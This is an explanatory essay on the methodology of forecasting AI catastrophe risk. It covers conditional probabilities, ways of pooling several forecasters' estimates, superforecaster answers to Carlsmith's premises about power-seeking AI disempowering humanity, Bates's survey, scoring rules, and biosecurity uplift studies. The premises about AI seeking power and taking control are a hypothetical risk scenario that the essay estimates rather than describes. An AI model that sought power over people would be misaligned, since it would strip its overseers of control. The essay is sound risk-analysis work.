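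Reversing the order means supposing that the outcome has happened and estimating the probability that every premise was true. For Silver's chain, that probability would have been close to 100%, because a nominee has almost certainly got through the earlier stages. The reversed chain then reduces to a direct estimate of Trump's chances. For the forecaster, whose chain gives 12% and whose overall risk estimate is 17%, the probability is 12 ÷ 17, or 71%. If the forecaster had instead thought that only half of all catastrophes would fit the chain, the overall risk would have to be 12% ÷ 50%, or 24%.

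The last test is to state the negation. Asking only for the probability of "no catastrophe" achieves little, because most people will subtract their first answer from 100%, and support theory predicts that the two answers will add up to about 100%. The author should instead write a chain of premises that leads to survival, as Soares did. Of 100 futures in which the capability trend continues, the forecaster's chain for catastrophe covers 24. A chain for survival might require that companies release no AI systems with dangerous goals (0.5) and that nobody uses AI to cause a catastrophe (0.88), which covers 44. Neither chain covers the other 32. To keep the conditional estimate at 30%, the forecaster has to put a catastrophe in 6 of those 32 and survival in 26. The forecaster can defend this split because people contain the dangerous systems in 20 of the 26, and too few people die in the other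 6 to count as a catastrophe. An author who can't give reasons like these has assumed survival by default in the futures that neither chain covers.

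## Combining conditional estimates from several people

Ines and Tom are experts with opposite views of the running example. Ines is 90% confident that the capability trend will continue to 2030, and she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does. Tom gives the trend a 10% chance of continuing and puts the risk at 90% if it does. They disagree about both questions, but both assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the trend continuing and a catastrophe following.

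Averaging the two experts' answers to each question gives 50% for the trend and 50% for the conditional risk. Multiplying those averages gives 25%, almost three times either expert's own estimate.

It is safer to average their whole pictures of the future. Here are 100 equally likely futures for each of them:

| | Ines | Tom | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend continues, catastrophe | 9 | 9 | 18 |
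| Trend continues, no catastrophe | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Trend stops | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trend continues in 100 of the 200 futures, and 18 of those contain a catastrophe. The combined P(Y|X) is therefore 18%, and the combined probability of both is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%, as both experts said. The simple average of 50% is too high because it counts Tom's 10 futures with a continuing trend as heavily as Ines's 90. When the experts have equal weight, the correct formula is:

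combined P(Y|X) = [P₁(X) × P₁(Y|X) + P₂(X) × P₂(Y|X)] ÷ [P₁(X) + P₂(X)]

Averaging the answers to each question separately can also give too low a result. If Ines gave 0.9 to both questions and Tom gave 0.1 to both, their joint probabilities would be 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Multiplying the average answers to the two questions would still give 0.25. The average joint probability minus this product equals the covariance between the two sets of answers, which measures whether people who give high answers to one question also tend to give high answers to the other. The covariance is −0.16 in the original example and +0.16 in this one.

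### How superforecasters answered Carlsmith's premises

This problem affects the best-known group estimate of Carlsmith's six premises. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paid for it through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered the questions independently. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. The final round was in May 2023, and the group's figure for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

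| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given by the forecasters | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

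In September 2022, the group's overall answer was about a third of the product of its medians. In May 2023, it was about five times the product, because the overall answer had risen and the product had fallen.

This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake, because medians don't follow the product rule. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first person gives them 100% and 20%, the second gives them 20% and 100%, and the third gives them both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and the product of the medians is 4%. But two of the three people put the chance of both premises at 20%, so the median for the conclusion is 20%. That is five times the product, the same ratio as in May 2023.

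The premises still show where the group disagreed with Carlsmith. The May medians for the first four multiply to about 10%, close to his 13.5%, so the forecasters seem to have roughly agreed with him on how likely power-seeking AI was to cause $1 trillion of damage. The last two multiply to 2% for the group and 38% for him. Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the group's estimate. He pointed out that the last premise, whether losing all power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a question of ethics, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on that.

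These figures date from 2022 and 2023, so they shouldn't be quoted as what superforecasters think now.

### What the individual answers add

Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave a number for every premise in September 2022. Multiplying each person's six answers gives 20 estimates of the risk, with an average of 1.5% and a median of about 0.14%. The average is much higher than the median because two forecasters, at 16% and 8%, account for 80% of the sum of the estimates.

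For each premise, the table shows the simple average and the conditional probability calculated from the averages of the 20 forecasters' joint probabilities.

| Premise | Simple average | From the averaged joint probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | 61% | 61% |
| Incentives | 79% | 78% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 51% | 55% |
| Power-Seeking | 33% | 36% |
| Disempowerment | 18% | 20% |
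| Catastrophe | 61% | 78% |
| All six | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The biggest change is in the last row before the total. The two forecasters who gave the highest probability to humanity losing all power put the probability that this would be a catastrophe at 98% and 99%. Several others thought a catastrophe very unlikely even if humanity lost all power, but most of them also thought that loss almost certainly wouldn't happen. Their answers therefore get little weight when we condition on it happening.

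On the multiple-stage fallacy, each forecaster in the survey also had to consider whether multiplying gave a different figure from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Of the 17 people whose figures we can compare, 13 gave an overall figure equal to the product of their premise probabilities (apart from rounding), three gave a higher one and one gave a lower one. The 13 matches don't show that multiplying was harmless, since anyone who just multiplied would match too. Of the three who gave a higher figure, one gave 5% overall with premises that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with premises that multiply to 0.4%. These two may have been thinking of catastrophes outside the chain.

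An eighteenth forecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of a term in the first premise, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers. The averaged premise probabilities multiply to about 0.005%, but the averaged overall figure is 0.1%, so the mismatch seen with Ines and Tom can arise even when one person gives all the answers.

### Checking the 1% against the AGI forecasts

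In May 2023, the superforecasters also gave medians of 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Conditional on AGI existing by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed because it lost control of AGI. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%.

The 2.4% is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's chain, as it should be, because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and doesn't require all of his premises. If every catastrophe in the chain also counts toward the 2.4%, then about 58% of it comes from catastrophes after 2070 or outside the chain. Using the 0.2% product instead of the 1% would raise this share to more than 90%, which is possible but would need explaining.

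The comparison is loose. The same group gave an 80% chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, twice its figure for AGI existing by then. Both numbers can be right because the definitions differ, although Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justify such a large gap. A catastrophe caused by an APS system that falls short of AGI would count toward the 1% but not the 2.4%. The 2.4% also leaves out AGI that first arrives after 2070. If AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 is just as dangerous, the total rises to 60% × 6%, or 3.6%. These figures are also products of medians, so the forecasters might have given different answers if asked about the combinations directly.

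### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Courts face a similar choice. Suppose a committee of three votes on whether the trend will continue, and on whether a catastrophe will follow if it does:

| | Will the trend continue? | Catastrophe if it does? | Both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee predicts a catastrophe if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can find that each condition for liability holds while most of the judges think the defendant isn't liable. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting rule can guarantee consistent verdicts on linked questions if it has to work for any set of consistent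 opinions, treat all voters alike and decide every statement in the same way.

A group's median estimate is above 1% when most of its members' estimates are above 1%, so taking the median works like a majority vote. In May 2023, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.2% by the premise-based method and 1% by the conclusion-based method.

It makes sense for a court to vote on premises because later courts need to know its reasons. For a risk estimate, the better reason to do so is that different people may know about different premises. If Ines studies the chip industry and Tom studies how AI systems fail, an author might multiply her 90% for the trend by his 90% for the risk given the trend, which gives 81%. If their fields were swapped, the author would instead multiply Tom's 10% for the trend by Ines's 10% for the risk given the trend, which gives 1%.

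This method can mislead when people imagine the same condition coming true in different ways. Tom thinks the trend will probably stop, so when he supposes that it continues, he may be imagining a reckless race between companies. Ines may expect it to continue in a world much like today's. His 90% could be right for the futures he has in mind but much too high for hers. Before combining their estimates, the author should ask Tom how likely the outcome would be if the trend continued in the way Ines expects.

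### Linear and geometric pooling

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. The averages so far are examples of linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities people give to an event A. The weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, add up to 1:

P(A) = w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A) + ...

Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, using the weights as powers. It does this for each possible future s, then multiplies every result by the same number c to make the new probabilities add up to 1:

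P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × ...

When there are only two possibilities, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25.

Suppose Ines and Tom both put the risk at 4% if the trend stops. With equal weights, the two methods give:

| Future | Ines | Tom | Linear | Geometric |
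| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend continues, catastrophe | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1875 |
| Trend continues, no catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.1875 |
| Trend stops, catastrophe | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Trend stops, no catastrophe | 0.096 | 0.864 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Ines's overall risk is 9.4% and Tom's is 12.6%. The linear pool gives 11%, but the geometric pool gives about 21%, which is higher than either estimate. Geometric pooling lowers the probabilities of the futures they disagree about, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 then raises the probability of the future they agree on from 9% to almost 19%. If they had pooled only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the geometric method would also have given 11%. Anyone who uses it therefore has to say which possibilities they pooled, whereas linear pooling gives the same answer however the futures are divided.

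Geometric pooling handles new information better than linear pooling. Suppose 2030 arrives and the trend has continued. Ines now puts the risk at 10% and Tom at 90%. Pooling these new figures gives 50% by either method. Before the news, the geometric pool already implied a 50% risk conditional on the trend continuing (0.1875 ÷ 0.375), but the linear pool implied 18%. Geometric pooling commutes with learning, so the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after the news.

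A group that uses linear pooling can avoid the mismatch by changing its weights. Ines gave the trend nine times Tom's probability of continuing, so once it has continued, her weight should be nine times his. The new pool is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%, as before. Someone who began by thinking that Ines and Tom were equally likely to have the right set of probabilities should reason this way. The reweighting is less convincing if Ines was right about the trend because she understands chip supply, since that is little evidence that she understands AI catastrophes.

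Linear pooling can also make unrelated events look connected. Suppose Ines gives a 90% chance to rain in Oslo on Tuesday and a 30% chance to an AI catastrophe, while Tom gives 10% and 2%. Both think the weather is irrelevant to the catastrophe. The linear pool puts the risk of catastrophe at 16%, but at 27% if it rains in Oslo, because rain would suggest that Ines is the better forecaster. The geometric pool gives about 9% whether or not it rains. Geometric pooling always keeps two events independent if everyone in the group considers them independent and the pool covers every combination of the two events happening or not happening.

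For AI risk, the choice between linear and geometric pooling matters most when some estimates are near zero. Among the earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk at 65%, and Thorstad's answers multiplied to 0.00002%. A linear pool of the two gives 32.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.06%. If Thorstad's answers had multiplied to 0.2% instead, the linear pool would barely have changed, but the geometric pool would have risen to almost 6%.

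The geometric pool's sensitivity to very small estimates is useful when people have good evidence for the difference between one in 500 and one in five million, but it is hard to see what evidence could support such a fine distinction here. An estimate of exactly zero is a bigger problem, because it makes the pool zero whatever anyone else thinks. One superforecaster's recorded figure for Disempowerment is 0.0%, which would set the whole group's estimate to zero if taken literally.

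### Bates's 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's 2022 contest, the health economist Bates used a geometric mean to get a very low headline estimate, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, given that somebody invents AGI.

Bates surveyed 42 people recruited through online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that AGI had been invented, and they distinguished an AI that escapes control from one that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Bates combined the answers to each question using the geometric mean of the odds, and multiplying the resulting probabilities gives 18.7%. Multiplying ordinary averages would have given 9.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their combined answer was 23.2%.

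To get from there to 1.6%, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilizations. For each premise, a computer picks one of the survey answers at random. It multiplies the six answers it has picked, which may come from six different people, and records the product. Bates repeated this 5,000 times, which produced a wide spread of risks. There are several ways to summarize it:

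| Summary of the 5,000 products | Risk | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | Add up the risks and divide by 5,000 |
| Median | Just under 3% | Find the risk that half the products are below |
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | Multiply the odds, take the 5,000th root and turn the result back into a probability |

The three differ because a low answer pulls a product down more than a high answer can raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a 100% answer to the last question leaves the product unchanged. Many of the products are therefore tiny, and a few are large. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that a single average hides this.

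The Future Fund would have treated a figure below 7% as a major change from its own 15%. Of the two averages, 1.6% and 9.65%, only 1.6% would have met that standard, so whether the combined estimate counted as a major change depended on which average was right.

### Which average should a credence be?

Several readers objected that if the 5,000 products stand for worlds we might live in, our credence must be their arithmetic mean. This follows from the law of total probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether our world has a 1% or a 49% risk of catastrophe. In 200 futures, 100 of each kind, we would expect 1 + 49 = 50 catastrophes, so our credence should be 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

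Using the wrong estimate can lead someone to turn down a good bet. Suppose you win $80 if the catastrophe happens and lose $20 if it doesn't, and money still matters afterward. At the true probability of 25%, you gain $5 on average. Someone using 9% would expect to lose about $11 and would turn the bet down.

A simpler test using Bates's own results shows that a credence of 1.6% is too low. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%, so those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall probability of a catastrophe.

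Bates replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the spread of risks was the real point. A house might have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, averaged over a small chance that a terrible electrician did the wiring, which would make the risk 50%, and a large chance that someone competent did it, which would make the risk 1%. The owner should then find out who did the wiring, but couldn't tell that from the 10% alone. Bates is right about that, and the essay's advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low doesn't depend on the 1.6%. But until the owner finds out, 10% is still the right figure for the chance of a fire in the coming year.

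It is less clear that the survey shows how likely each kind of world is, because the spread in Bates's results comes from disagreement between people, which is different from uncertainty about the world. If all 42 people had answered 50% because they thought alignment was either very easy or very hard and couldn't tell which, the simulation would show no spread, even though everyone thought a safe world and a dangerous one were both possible.

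Random picking can also pair one person's answer with another's. With Ines and Tom, the four products 0.09, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.09 would be equally common. Their mean is 0.25, the same wrong answer that averaging each question separately gives. The 0.81 and the 0.01 each combine one person's view of the trend with the other's view of the risk, and neither person believes either number. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

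The survey answers look correlated. Bates counted 19 answers below 10%, all from ten of the 42 respondents, so about 24% of respondents gave at least one very low answer. If those 19 answers were distributed at random, at least 37% of the simulated chains would contain one. When Bates instead multiplied each person's own answers, the geometric mean of the products was 2.3%.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few people's answers. When Bates removed extreme answers, including the lowest 10% for each question, the estimate rose to about 7%. Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because odds can't be calculated for the original values. Changing them to 0.1% and 99.9% would have been just as easy to defend and given different results.

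### Who is in the group

Who is surveyed can matter more than which formula combines their estimates. Almost everyone in Bates's survey gave a risk above 1.6%. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of the 44 answers was 1.9%. The general public might well have given lower numbers.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament that tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in various fields. One question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Pooling the two medians with equal weights gives 7% by the linear method and 5% by the geometric one. The choice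 of method changes the result less than leaving out either group would.

A group can discuss a question without considering its members' reasons. One participant in the tournament later wrote that their subgroup had barely argued. A published median should come with a description of how people reached it.

### The order of work

For most claims about AI catastrophe, the steps should go in this order:

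1. Ask each person for P(X), P(Y|X) and P(Y|not-X), and work out their probabilities for all four kinds of future.
2. Show each person the overall risk their answers imply, and let them revise any answer that now looks wrong.
3. Combine the probabilities for each kind of future across people. Linear pooling with equal weights is a sensible default.
4. Work out the group's conditional probabilities from the combined figures.

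As an example, take the forecaster from the running example and a colleague who gives 0.8 for P(X), 0.05 for P(Y|X) and 0.01 for P(Y|not-X):

| | Forecaster | Colleague | Averaging each answer | Combining the futures first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(X) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| P(Y given X) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.146 |
| P(Y given not-X) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| P(Y) | 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.106 |

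The colleague is more confident that the trend will continue, so their low estimate of P(Y|X) gets more weight in the combined estimate. The combined P(Y) is 0.106, the average of the two people's estimates of P(Y). Averaging each of their answers separately and then calculating P(Y) from those averages gives 0.123.

With a longer chain, each person should give a probability for every premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and a separate estimate for catastrophes outside the chain. The superforecasters' September answers were detailed enough to provide the estimates inside the chain. If a study published only medians, as for May 2023, nobody can recover the joint estimates from them, and it is better to quote the group's direct answer than to multiply the medians.

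An author may have reason to depart from the default. If a group plans to ask everyone for new estimates once the condition is settled and pool them with the same weights, geometric pooling will keep its figures consistent. If people clearly know about different premises, the author can weight them differently on each premise, after checking that they are imagining the same kind of future. In either case, the author should publish the individual estimates along with the pooled one, so that readers can try another pooling rule and, once the condition is settled, see who expected that outcome.

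## Testing conditional forecasts when the condition comes true or fails

Ines and Tom disagree about both the capability trend and the risk. On January 1, 2030, they will find out whose forecast of the trend was closer. If the trend has continued, they can also start to test their estimates of the risk. If it has stopped, nobody can ever test those estimates, because they were only about futures in which it continued.

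### Scoring a forecast only if its condition holds

A conditional forecast works like a bet that is called off if the condition fails, as in conditional prediction markets. If the condition holds, the forecast is scored like any other. A common choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't.

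Here are the penalties for three estimates of P(Y|X), the risk if the trend continues:

| What happens | Ines, who said 0.1 | Our forecaster, who said 0.3 | Tom, who said 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend continues, catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Trend continues, no catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Trend stops | No score | No score | No score |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. If the trend continues, our forecaster expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, for reporting 0.3. Reporting 0.5 or 0.1 instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.25. The 50% chance of getting no score halves all these figures, so 0.3 is still the best number to report.

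This works only if a forecast gets no score when its condition fails. If the forecast counted as a wrong prediction of catastrophe when the trend stopped, the best number to report would be 0.15, the probability that the trend continues and a catastrophe follows. If it counted as a correct prediction, the best number would be 0.65, the probability of the material conditional.

People can exploit the rule by making alarming forecasts about conditions they don't expect to hold, since they will rarely face a penalty. Scoring P(X) as well fixes this. If the trend continues, Ines's penalty for her forecast of the trend is 0.01, and Tom's is 0.81. If it stops, Tom does better on the trend, but nobody can tell from that result whether his warning about the danger was right.

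One result rarely shows which of two close estimates is better. If the trend continues and there is no catastrophe, that favors Ines over Tom by 9 to 1, because she gave that result 90% and he gave it 10%. It favors her over our forecaster, who gave it 70%, by only 1.3 to 1. Ten separate results like this would favor her over our forecaster by about 12 to 1. Even a good record would show only that she knows what tends to accompany a condition, not that she knows what would happen if a government brought it about.

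### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. In every future where somebody can calculate them, the outcome is recorded as 0 and the penalty is the forecast squared, so a forecast of 0% scores best. Someone who believes the risk is 20% would get a better score in all of those futures by forecasting 0%. A cash prize for accuracy would have the same flaw.

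The catastrophe in the running example needn't kill everyone, so survivors could in principle score the forecasts. But they would have only one result, and might have to wait until 2040 for it.

Researchers can instead score the same people's forecasts of smaller, earlier events. The scores give some evidence about the forecasters' judgment, but someone can be good at predicting test results or laboratory experiments without being good at predicting catastrophes.

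### What to believe once the condition holds

Forecasters can update as soon as the condition comes true, long before anyone can score the forecast. Our forecaster currently gives Y an overall probability of 0.17. After learning that the trend has continued to 2030, the forecaster should raise it to 0.30, the old value of P(Y|X). This follows the rule of conditionalization, which applies when a person becomes certain of X, still stands by the old P(Y|X), and has learned nothing else that bears on Y.

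That last requirement is hard to meet because, by 2030, the forecaster will also know whether the United States and China have laws that allow a regulator to block dangerous models. The forecaster's estimate was 5% with those laws and about 47% without them, so the new estimate should be close to one of those figures, and the forecaster may never have a reason to believe 30%. In general, if the forecaster learns another fact E along with X, the new estimate should be P(Y|X and E).

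How a condition comes true can be another fact of this kind. Suppose the trend continues in 50 futures and 15 of them end in catastrophe, a risk of 30%. In 10 of the 50, AI reaches the 2030 threshold years early, and 6 of those 10 end in catastrophe. The risk is then 60% when AI reaches the threshold early and about 23% when it doesn't. Someone who sees AI pass the threshold in 2027 and moves to 30% has accounted for the trend continuing but not for the early date.

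An event can also provide much of the same evidence as the condition without meeting its definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecast conditional on such a restriction still couldn't be scored, but anyone who had made one would have good reason to reconsider their overall estimate.

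### A condition that came true years early

The best real test case so far comes from biosecurity. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3% (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

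The researchers then asked how the answer would change under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving problems with experiments. On that condition, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' results were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, specifies that participants were to imagine AI achieving this result in the first quarter of 2026.

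Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably reached another of the thirteen capabilities.

The experts' two figures imply a probability of at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%, that a model would pass the test, which is consistent with expecting that result after 2030. Someone who held exactly those two estimates and then learned only that a model had passed should have raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

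The experts also estimated how much safeguards could reduce the risk, but under a different condition. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders. Because the 0.4% estimate assumes the flu condition, it isn't a corrected version of the 1.5% estimate.

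The institute doesn't appear to have published a later survey of the same panel, so nobody knows whether its members moved to 1.5%.

### A later panel with the same baseline

In a later study by the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked nearly the same question of a different group: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Although o3 had already passed the test, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

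The survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of basic lab tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters' median predictions were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. Five people in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did.

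Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This evidence seems to justify a small change. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report on the trial, combines all the tasks and estimates that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices slightly worse or more than twice as good. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. Much stronger models have also come out since.

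Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecaster would put the epidemic risk at 0.7%. The forecasters didn't expect this to happen soon. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If Active Site repeats the trial, researchers can score those predictions and check whether the forecasters change their risk estimates as they said they would.

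The study shows one way to use scores on other questions when the final outcome is too rare to test. Parry and colleagues ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative forecasts. Among the 15 people with the best scores, the median estimate of epidemic risk fell from 0.18% at the start to 0.10% at the end. This is some reason to prefer a lower figure, but the 12 questions are very different from the question of epidemic risk, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of 15 people was arbitrary.

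### Why the baseline was still 0.3%

The experts said 1.5% if AI passed the test, but some months after AI passed it, the figure was still 0.3%. They may have failed to revise their forecast as they said they would, but there are several other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the two studies asked different people. In the later study, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold range. When opinions vary this much, the medians of two small panels could plausibly differ by a factor of five even if nothing had happened between the studies. If the later panel had answered before o3 came out, its baseline might have been well below 0.3%.

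Safeguards may explain part of it. An estimate for 2028 includes whatever protections each forecaster expects by then, and AI companies had begun to build filters against dangerous biology questions. But the 2025 panel's lower figure also depended on proprietary models and compulsory screening, so a forecaster would need to expect much more than filters for their estimate to return fully to the baseline.

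The later study also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, even if they kill fewer than 100,000 people. This broader outcome is easier to reach, so if the change had any effect, it should have raised the estimate.

The wording of the conditions is more revealing. The 2025 panel gave 1.5% if AI did well on a written test, while the later panel gave 0.7% if AI made novices five times as successful in a real laboratory. The lower figure for the laboratory result is strange, because that result would be much more direct evidence of danger. The 2025 experts expected AI to reach the test score in the 2030s, so when they supposed that it had done so by early 2026, they may have pictured AI that was far ahead of schedule in every way that mattered. If they did, the actual model passed the test without being able to do everything else they had pictured. Their 1.5% would then be a reasonable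 estimate for a situation that didn't occur, and people who learned about o3 were right not to adopt it.

The trial supports this reading, since it showed a gap between test scores and practical help. But it can't explain the later panel's first estimate of 0.3%, because the forecasters made that estimate before they knew the results. At the time, they expected AI to roughly double the novices' success rate.

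Nearly half of the later panel didn't change their estimate after the trial, even though the results surprised most of them. Some may have failed to update when they should have, but keeping the same estimate can also be reasonable. For example, a forecaster who thinks the danger comes from trained scientists learns little from a trial of novices.

The two medians don't show which explanation is right, and they are weak evidence that anyone was inconsistent. The institute could find out by asking the 2025 panel for both figures again. If members now put the risk at 0.3% both overall and given that AI has passed the test, they have changed their minds about what the test means. If they put it at 0.3% overall but still at 1.5% given that AI has passed, either they haven't heard about o3 or their estimates are incoherent.

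### Asking the same forecasters again

Two of the institute's newer projects make this kind of check easier. One is a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly. In the survey that included the question about government restrictions, the institute also asked the panel about an AI catastrophe defined almost exactly as in the running example.

| Deadline | Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median expert, if it is rapid |
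| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. After 2030, the institute can ask the same experts for their overall estimates and see whether these have moved toward the ones they gave for the scenario that came true. It should also ask what else they have learned, because four years of news about things other than the pace of AI progress could also change their estimates.

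The other project shortens the wait to six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts by four leading AI models. On September 10, 2026, the models' median forecast for the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.47%. When each model assumed that the record would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its risk estimate typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

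In March 2027, anyone can compare the new forecasts with these. But the dashboard uses the models with the highest scores on the index, and those may be different by then. If they are, the comparison will have the same problem as the two biosecurity panels. To avoid this, the institute would need to put the question to the original four models again.

### Choosing conditions that are worth watching

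We would learn very little from many conditions even if they came true. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find more useful ones. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then asked which events, each at least 10% likely, would change that probability most. An expert might name an event that could happen by 2030, and then another that could happen by 2050 and would matter if the first had happened. The result is a tree of conditional probabilities.

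The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer.

The Brier score offers one simple way to calculate this. In the running example, P(Y) is 0.17, so the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. If the forecaster first learned whether the trend continues, the expected penalty would be the average of 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.124. Knowing for certain whether a catastrophe will happen would reduce the penalty to zero. Learning about the trend is therefore worth about 12% as much as learning the outcome itself.

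Learning whether a dramatic event will happen can be worth less than this. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident that would raise the forecaster's estimate from 17% to 90%. Finding out whether it will happen is worth only about 4% as much as the oracle, because the incident almost certainly won't happen, and learning that would hardly change the estimate.

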